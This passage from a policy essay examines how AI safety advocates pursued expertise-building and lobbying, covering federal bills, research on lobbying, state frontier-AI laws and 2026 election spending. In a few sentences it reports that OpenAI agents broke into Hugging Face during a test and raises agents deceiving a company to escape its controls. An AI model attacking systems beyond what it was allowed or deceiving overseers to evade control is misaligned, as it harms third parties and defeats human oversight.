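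The House task force's former leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, continued its work in April 2026 by introducing a bill that packages more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both have since sponsored stronger measures. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Biden's order did not include that power. The act was still pending at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act's Democratic co-author was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte.

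Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act shows why expertise still matters once politicians want to act. He and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill as introduced might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it, a gap that a knowledgeable aide could have caught with another week.

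### How long each kind of achievement lasted

| Achievement | What weakened or ended it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | A new president's signature | Repealed, with a voluntary testing scheme in its place |
| British institute | A new name, but no loss of its role | Operating, with about eight times the American budget |
| American institute | New priorities and frequent changes of director | Operating as CAISSI, without a permanent leader |
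| Officials hired in 2023 and 2024 | The election, resignations and dismissals | No public count of those who remain |
| General AI safety statute | Congress never passed one | Several bills pending |

The institutions lasted better than the order, probably because they were useful even to people who disagreed with their founders. A president who wants American AI to dominate still needs to know what a new model can do. Requirements on companies are less useful to a new administration, and the companies have a reason to lobby against them.

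Appointees who lose their jobs keep what they know. According to Pirate Wires, most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI companies. They could return to government under a later president. Nguyen's dismissal suggests that career officials are less secure than 80,000 Hours assumed in 2019.

The older statutes are still in force. A future president could try to use the Defense Production Act to restore the reporting duty without asking Congress, and Buchanan pointed out that Trump, like Biden, has used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts. A new statute could give the testing centre similar stability. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such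 a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would still need someone to run it and funding from Congress every year.

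## What research finds about staff, expertise and lobbying in legislatures

Congress heard plenty of expert advice about AI in 2023 and 2024 but passed no general safety law. Green-Lowe would blame a shortage of advocates, while a supporter of fellowships could say that Congress needed many more well-informed aides. This one case can't show who is right, but political scientists have studied what influences legislators on many other subjects.

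### How often lobbying succeeds

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, set out to study a representative sample of issues, whereas most accounts of lobbying start with a famous victory or a scandal. They drew organisations from US lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active the most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

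The researchers counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", even if those people never worked together. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four years. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues lasted at least six years.

A bill can fail even if its supporters are rich, the public likes it and no one misunderstands it. In one failed campaign, which began in 1999, telephone companies tried to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) report in *Does Money Buy Power?* that nearly 100 groups supported the campaign, including consumer organisations, and that nobody organised against it. The House passed the bill with two votes against. Senate leaders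 had other priorities, so supporters attached the measure to a spending bill as a last chance, but the president vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, which ended any hope of cutting the tax.

### What money buys

Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between a group's resources and its success. They looked at lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, membership and several other measures. None had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When they compared the sides on each issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time.

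Money can still matter. Two companies that hire equally expensive lawyers may each win half their cases, but a company that went to court without a lawyer would probably do much worse. On most of the 98 issues the two sides were fairly evenly matched, partly because when a rich group entered a fight, it tended to draw in rich opponents. Sides also mixed different kinds of groups. Drug companies, for example, joined AIDS activists to ask for money for medicines, although the two usually fought over prices.

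One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy were the richer side on seven of these and won six. Challengers were richer on the other 12, and policy changed on five. The researchers take this as a sign that the richer side tends to win when the gap is this large, but five in 12 is about the same rate of change as in the whole sample.

Their statistical model gives a clearer picture because it holds other influences constant. These are its estimates for the first two years. "Poorer" and "richer" mean at the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to the other side.

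| What differs | Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders are richer instead of poorer | Existing policy survives | Rises from 76% to 94% |
| Challengers are richer instead of poorer | Policy changes | Rises from 17% to 32% |
| The administration pushes for change | Existing policy survives | Falls from 88% to 29% |
| The administration defends existing policy | Policy changes | Falls from 24% to 6% |

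Resources helped both sides, but the effect faded over four years. The president's position mattered far more, although the administration was active on only about a third of the issues.

Other research suggests that a few groups have unusual power. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most established interest groups help predict which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both findings can be true, because total spending on the two sides may cancel out while a small top tier of groups still tends to get the policies it wants. If so, the AI companies' standing in Washington would be a better measure of their power than their lobbying budgets.

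The sample also leans towards Congress and probably undercounts disputes that only an agency handles, so it is a poor guide to campaigns like Nvidia's against the chip controls.

### Free help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their job is to change minds. Buying votes isn't a convincing explanation either. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) cite a careful study of the 1985 farm bill, which estimated that farm groups had bought votes with only $180 in extra contributions. They remark that this is a very low price for a legislator's vote.

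Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mostly a form of free help for legislators who share the lobbyist's goals. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little staff time for all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two. The lobbyist writes speeches, analyses policy, drafts amendments and finds out how colleagues will vote, so the legislator can do more to advance their shared goals. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator who said lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would otherwise take him hours to learn by reading.

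Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist offers ten hours of free research on the subject. If the office still wants to spend a fifth of its time on AI, it will devote 22 of its 110 hours to it and move eight of its own hours to other subjects. AI gains only two hours from the lobbyist's ten. An office that spent 60 hours on AI would go up to 66, which is why lobbyists prefer to help their strongest allies.

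Lobbyists can do better by offering help that depends on the office's own work, such as developing an amendment with one of its aides. If the lobbyist adds half an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, and the office keeps spending its original 20, AI gets 30 hours. The lobbyist again gives ten hours, but this time all ten go to AI. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works like this, and that the offer may even lead an office to take time away from other issues.

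A fellowship fits the same model, since a foundation pays for work that a legislator's office would otherwise have to do without. But the office can give a fellow any task. The TechCongress fellow who hoped to work on consumer protection, for example, ended up on a broadband bill. An hour of a lobbyist's help may therefore increase an office's work on AI more than an hour of a fellow's. However, a fellow is there every day and may change what the office wants. The model leaves out this effect because it takes legislators' aims as given.

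The model also explains why legislators meet with groups that have neither money to donate nor voters to mobilise. A group does not need a campaign fund if it has useful expertise and the right allies. Hall and Deardorff's examples include the Cato Institute, a think tank, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

This is a theory, not a test, though it accounts for some well-documented behaviour. If it is right, help offered to uncommitted legislators will mostly be wasted. In 2018 hardly anyone in Congress was committed to reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a lobbyist would have had few allies to help. By autumn 2023 several senators were working on AI legislation, so the same help would have been much more useful.

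### Contacts and knowledge

What clients pay for can also indicate what lobbyists supply. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists who had donated to a politician's campaign as connected to that politician, and lobbyists who worked on a narrow range of issues as experts.

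When a legislator moved to a different committee, say from health to defence, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on the new committee's issues. A lobbyist hired only for knowledge of health policy would have had no reason to switch. Expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but the experts among their contacts were more likely than the others to come from the opposing party. Clients paid more for both connections and expertise, but the premium for connections was more consistent.

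Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated contacts from expertise more cleanly by looking at lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a contact but still knew just as much about policy. The lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent and stayed lower for a long time, and the drop was larger if the senator had been more senior. The remaining revenue may not all come from expertise, since most lobbyists know more than one politician.

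This is a problem for the idea of career capital. 80,000 Hours advised people to build both knowledge and relationships, but a relationship can lose much of its value when one person leaves office. A former fellow who understands how developers train AI models can use that knowledge under any administration.

However, the market for lobbyists rewarded subject knowledge less than supporters of capacity-building might expect. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that specialists earned more when Congress became busy with their subject. Other lobbyists began to work on it too. Large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

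Both studies measure what clients pay, which may not show what changes laws. A company might spend heavily on a former aide's access and be no better off because its rival has done the same. A foundation that wants an official to understand AI is also paying for something different from a company that wants a meeting with a committee chairman.

### What aides add

*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) found that representatives who had employed the same aides were more alike in how they voted and how effective they were than one would otherwise expect. The study used employment records that show when aides moved between offices. The result suggests that aides do more than carry out instructions, and that a representative's choice of aides affects their votes and bills.

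Aides may choose to work for similar legislators, which would produce some of the same pattern. The result on voting doesn't hold everywhere. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff were not consistently more likely to vote together, and by some measures they were less likely to.

In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) studied the US House from 1994 to 2013. Members with experienced policy staff got more bills through the stages of the legislative process. The difference was mainly among committee chairs, who have the power to use good advice, and the most junior members, who have the most to learn.

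This finding only partly supports fellowships, because it concerns experience in Congress, which a machine-learning researcher on a one-year placement doesn't have. It better supports keeping former fellows on staff for several years, preferably with a committee chair.

A sudden loss of staff is a better test of what staff contribute than a comparison of offices that chose their own aides. In 1995 the House abolished its legislative service organisations, through which members had pooled money to employ shared staff. The members who led these organisations lost that help, while most of their colleagues did not. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes research that used this change to estimate how losing staff affected the leaders' effectiveness. A fellowship does roughly the reverse by adding a person to an office, but fellows are outsiders on short placements,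 unlike the aides who left in 1995.

Adam Zelizer tested expertise more directly by briefing state legislators on pending bills. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said that briefed legislators sponsored more of the bills, and that the effect spread to colleagues who shared an office with them. So information can change what legislators do even if nobody offers them money or votes. But adding their name to a bill is much less risky for legislators than defying party leaders in a close vote.

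### Calls from voters

In the sample of 98 federal issues, the amount of public attention an issue received was not significantly correlated with how much policy changed, either after two years (r = 0.04) or after four (r = 0.11). Groups with more members did no better than smaller ones.

A request from a legislator's own voters may work better than general attention. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get calls from constituents about a particular bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support it by about 12 percentage points. Random selection makes this stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between popular and unpopular bills. But state legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do, and we can't tell from a vote on one bill how they would respond on a subject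 that divides the parties.

AI safety advocates could reasonably conclude that making people anxious about AI is not enough. If the Michigan result carries over to Congress, advocates need a specific bill, a vote on it and constituents willing to call. They had none of these in spring 2023, when newspapers were running many warnings about AI.

### How far the findings apply to AI

For most of the period since 2018, the federal government had mostly no rules on advanced AI. Safety advocates had to change that, while their opponents in the industry only had to block new rules. In Baumgartner and colleagues' model, even challengers with more resources than their opponents had only about a one in three chance of success within two years, and the safety groups had fewer resources. The Center for AI Policy lobbied for two years, while most policy fights lasted at least six. We should have expected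 it not to get a major law passed in that time, however skilled it was.

That also counts against waiting. If lobbying usually takes years, a group that starts when AI becomes front-page news will probably still be introducing itself to legislators when attention moves on. This undermines the hope that expertise held in reserve could quickly be turned into legislation. Open Philanthropy also held back because it feared winning the wrong law, and this research doesn't show whether it was right to do so.

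The White House results support having people in the executive branch, where the network helped write the chip controls and Biden's order. They also show the weakness of relying on one president. In 1997 the Interior Department read an 1872 law more strictly, limiting the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry fought this in Congress and won only one exemption, but President George W. Bush's appointees dropped the policy. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers ended similarly.

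Rich opponents are a smaller obstacle if advocates can find a rich ally. Safety groups gained such an ally when Anthropic supported California's SB 53, though an AI company's support also adds to the suspicion that the law serves the company. The lack of staff who know about AI should make good outside briefings more valuable. Congressional staff were still asking the Center for AI Policy quite basic questions in 2025.

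Much of the disagreement between the two camps looks less important in a legislator's office. About 40 per cent of the advocates that Baumgartner and colleagues identified were government officials, and they worked closely with lobbyists who shared their goals. The officials could put a subject on the agenda and persuade colleagues, while the lobbyists had time to do research and count votes. A fellow in a senator's office and a lobbyist who visits that office could easily be working on the same amendment.

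Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates therefore matters less than whether anyone turns the research into something an office can use. A think-tank analyst who spends an afternoon explaining chip production to a committee's staff gives them the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe, whatever her job title. A researcher who publishes a long report but speaks to nobody in government doesn't provide that help, and Green-Lowe's complaint fully applies to that work.

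Most of the data come from before 2014, when few legislators had any reason to think about advanced AI. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have returned to the 98 issues to see whether the original winners are still ahead and whether business has gained on citizens' groups. If early defeats often turned into victories over 20 years, supporters of both strategies would have a better argument for patience, but that would not do much to reassure anyone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

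## The turn to lobbying after 2023 and what it won

Safety groups that began lobbying Congress in 2023 could expect a major law to take years, and Congress has not yet passed one. State legislatures moved faster. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed safety laws for companies that develop the most advanced AI. These laws are much weaker than the first bill the advocates wrote. OpenAI opposed that bill but supported the Illinois law.

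### Why safety groups went into open politics

In a letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The developers did not pause, but the letter weakened one of the main arguments for keeping quiet, that officials would dismiss the subject as science fiction. After the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, lobbyists could quote the industry when they raised the danger.

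Shorter timelines mattered too, because advocates who expected dangerous AI within a few years could not wait for a graduate to become a senior official. Polls suggested that voters would support them. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a Pew survey, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Neither poll shows that people would choose candidates based on the issue.

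The companies already had hundreds of lobbyists in Washington. The groups that joined the contest did several different jobs.

| Job | Main groups |
|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress | Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and, until 2025, the Center for AI Policy |
| Promoting state bills | Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action |
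| Public campaigns | Encode's coalition of youth and technology groups, parents' groups, Humans First |
| Spending on elections, for stricter rules | Public First, Guardrails Alliance |
| Spending on elections, for lighter rules | Leading the Future, Meta's American Technology Excellence Project |

### California's first bill

In 2023, California State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety law for comment, and he followed it with a full bill, SB 1047. Outside groups that help write and promote a California bill are called its "sponsors". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode.

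The bill would have put duties on developers of the most powerful models and on the cloud companies that rented them computing power. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks before using or releasing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have prohibited using a model only if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage.

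Opponents of SB 1047 included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision and had argued only that Congress should act instead. In August 2024 he accepted amendments that, Fortune (2024) reported, met many of the industry's concerns. The amendments were unlikely to satisfy OpenAI, because it objected to any state law.

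The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Democrats ran the state, so Republicans cannot have been the main obstacle. Some of the most prominent opponents were Democrats. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* names Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco, as well as Representative Zoe Lofgren, who wrote against the bill with seven colleagues from California. Newsom could veto the bill with little political risk because so much of his own party opposed it.

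### How the second bill became law

Newsom announced in his veto message that he would convene a group of AI experts. The group's June 2025 report recommended that the state require companies to be open about safety and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. He also worked with Newsom's office and approached the major AI companies directly, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). The sponsors were the same as for the vetoed bill, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

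Both strategies contributed to SB 53. Researchers supplied much of the content, as supporters of capacity-building would have hoped, but Newsom asked for their advice because lobbyists had put a bill on his desk that he did not want to sign. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign", which seems fair if the earlier bill's defeat counts as part of it.

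SB 53's compute threshold probably comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, which RAND's staff had helped to draft. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in section 4.2 of the order. Two texts could use the same round number by chance, but people writing an AI safety bill in 2025 would certainly have known Biden's order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the threshold became state law that September.

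The bill shrank a good deal on its way through the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that Wiener made to meet opponents' objections, including these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
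| Largest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

SB 53 also lets companies decide what their safety plans contain. They must publish the plans and follow them, but the law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Companies must also report on each new model, but they can do this in the technical document they publish at release, which several companies were already publishing.

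The companies probably changed their position more because of these concessions than because advocates persuaded them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Meta called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed the bill, so it was not simply what the industry wanted.

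Wiener narrowed the incidents that companies must report under SB 53, a cut that now looks harmful. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

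### New York and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that reached Governor Kathy Hochul required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. The last requirement resembled one in SB 1047.

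More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul urging her to sign the bill without weakening it, according to FeedBagel's *Illinois advances frontier AI safety bill to House*. She signed it in December, and New York amended it in early 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the definitions, duties and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws are now nearly identical. California's law has no rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so New York evidently removed its own, weakening the bill despite the parents' main request.

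Whoever wrote New York's original bill, much of the final law follows California's, and so comes indirectly from Newsom's experts and Wiener's sponsors. Once one large state had a law that the companies could accept, they had good reason to ask other states to copy it.

### Illinois and the return of audits

OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield, the Illinois capital, and took part in private talks about SB 315. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), the Senate heard nearly four dozen AI bills at two long hearings in April. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, had first backed a stricter measure that also required companies to protect children who use chatbots. She dropped it for SB 315 because of "red lines" that came up in the negotiations. Not every company wanted the weakest bill, since Anthropic had supported the stricter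 measure.

SB 315 largely copies the California and New York laws but adds an annual independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start in January 2028, and the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Companies must also publish reports of the audits and let employees raise concerns anonymously.

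TechNet, an industry association, objected that the audit rule would require auditors to make subjective judgments without national standards. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency requested or recommended amendments, which clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover. The Senate then passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House later passed it unanimously.

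Advocates affected the content of this law. Secure AI helped to shape the bill, supported the audit rule and asked for some of the amendments. A year earlier the group had co-sponsored SB 53, which lost its audit requirement. Capitol News Illinois' accounts of the negotiations mention no former fellows, although some may have worked for the organisations involved.

The auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, called the law "a huge step forward" but said a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. He wanted outsiders to judge whether a model was ready for release (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

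OpenAI's support was even more surprising than the vote. The company had recently backed an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said that OpenAI had never supported that provision and that its blanket endorsement had been an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI said it supported SB 315 because matching laws in several large states would amount to a national standard. Congress had not provided one, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer three similar laws to three different ones.

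Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack cannot explain the law. Other alarming news may have helped. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. The incidents of that summer better explain a later California law, SB 813, which Newsom signed in September and which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* quotes McNerney, the bill's author, linking it to that week's news about the threat from AI agents.

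### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on many state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Safety groups had campaigned against the ban, as had many others, including state officials from both parties.

The safety groups deserve little of the credit. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who supports a national standard, called the ban a "messaging amendment" in MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He said that its supporters had never expected it to get out of committee, and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House but not surprised by the Senate's decision. He might well have been playing down a defeat, but a small set of lobbying groups could not have moved 99 senators, and the result would probably have been the same without them.

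The safety groups were also defending existing policy in this fight, because states could already pass AI laws, and the side defending existing policy usually wins in Congress. The groups lack this advantage when they ask for new rules.

Supporters of preemption then tried other routes. Late in 2025, House Republican leaders failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures was a statute. But the measures may have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

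In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI safety bill. The bill, proposed by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the most advanced models to produce safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. It evidently did not hurt Fiefia with voters, since in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

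Congress returned to the subject in June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would face an audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers later signed a letter against the freeze.

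The draft, a Republican's federal bill, very likely took much of its text from SB 53, a California law that safety groups had sponsored. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes three provisions that are also in SB 53: a duty to publish a "frontier AI framework", a revenue threshold of $500 million, and a definition of catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

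In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, competing private organisations licensed by the government would check developers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed this model and now promotes it to policymakers. An organisation that both designs a policy and asks legislators to adopt it is hard to classify as doing either research or lobbying.

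As introduced, the act would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her party had won control of both chambers 16 days earlier, which probably explains the change better than lobbying does.

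### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a light federal framework in place of state rules. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to support candidates who favour regulation.

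*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News), which examined federal election records, reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from its donors and that Public First's main organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The $125 million is hard to check because Leading the Future announced the figure itself, while its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

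The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. One Leading the Future advertisement falsely claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Bores lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much, so spending alone doesn't explain the result.

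His defeat caused problems for the winners. Safety advocates mobilised, and many OpenAI employees protested about Brockman's donations. Brockman then dropped a plan to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
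| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners in November | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First's victories are equally hard to interpret, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran.

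Money from either side could have mattered more in the primaries, when fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then largely withdrew, with only 5 per cent of their direct spending going to contested races in November. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who leads a House Democratic commission on AI, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. The money may have decided that race.

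Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support later. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their choice. But the second question combined two subjects, and people may oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any view on catastrophic risk. Safety groups can claim little credit for voters' anger, and they can benefit from it only if new members of Congress respond with rules for advanced models.

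Some of those members know the subject well. Wiener won a House seat after Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported him, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on AI laws in Colorado's legislature. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

### What the campaigns cost

Opponents of lobbying had predicted that it would provoke the industry, and they were partly right. Companies had lobbyists long before SB 1047, but Leading the Future was new. It made an example of a legislator who had written a safety law, and legislators in other states could expect the same treatment if they wrote one. Yet Leading the Future's founders copied a cryptocurrency network that had nothing to do with AI safety, and they stood to gain from friendly politicians whether or not safety groups lobbied.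 Safety groups might have faced a similar opponent even if they had never asked for a law.

The dilution of the bills is easier to see. Advocates started by asking California to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and after two years of work they had won a requirement that companies publish safety plans. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that modest standards could either lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. So far there is more evidence that they lead to stronger ones. The audits that California dropped in 2025 returned in Illinois within a year, and the companies have accepted more than they did in 2024. However, while New York's legislature revived the ban on unreasonably dangerous models in the RAISE Act, the ban evidently did not make it into the final law.

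AI safety still has some support in both parties. Only five Illinois senators voted against SB 315, and a Republican in Utah introduced one of the boldest state bills. But all three states with laws for advanced AI developers have Democratic governors, and Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026. That campaign helped elect Democrats, but it may have made Republican votes in the U.S. Senate harder to win. Most bills there need 60 votes, so Democrats, with 56 seats, must win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result.

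### Whether lobbying and expertise compete

The two strategies compete for only some of the same money. Public First spent more on one election than CSET received for five years from Open Philanthropy's first grant. But about half of Public First's money came from a company that wanted to influence elections and would have been unlikely to give it to a think tank. Charities are not allowed to take part in election campaigns, so much of the money for capacity-building could not have gone to Public First.

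Competition for money is sharper among small groups that depend on individual donors. The Center for AI Policy closed because it could not raise the roughly $150,000 a month it needed. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores in a single primary would have funded the center for more than eight years at that rate. It is hard to say whether that would have been a better use of the money, since the center never got a bill passed.

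Reputation is a more serious problem, because critics do not distinguish between lobbying and building expertise. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, responded to a list of SB 1047's supporters by writing "EA just doing EA things", having noticed that many of them had ties to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety also had funding from Open Philanthropy. Such attacks can also harm a fellow in a Republican office who has never lobbied. But staying quiet had not protected the fellowships either, since Politico published its investigation of them in October 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

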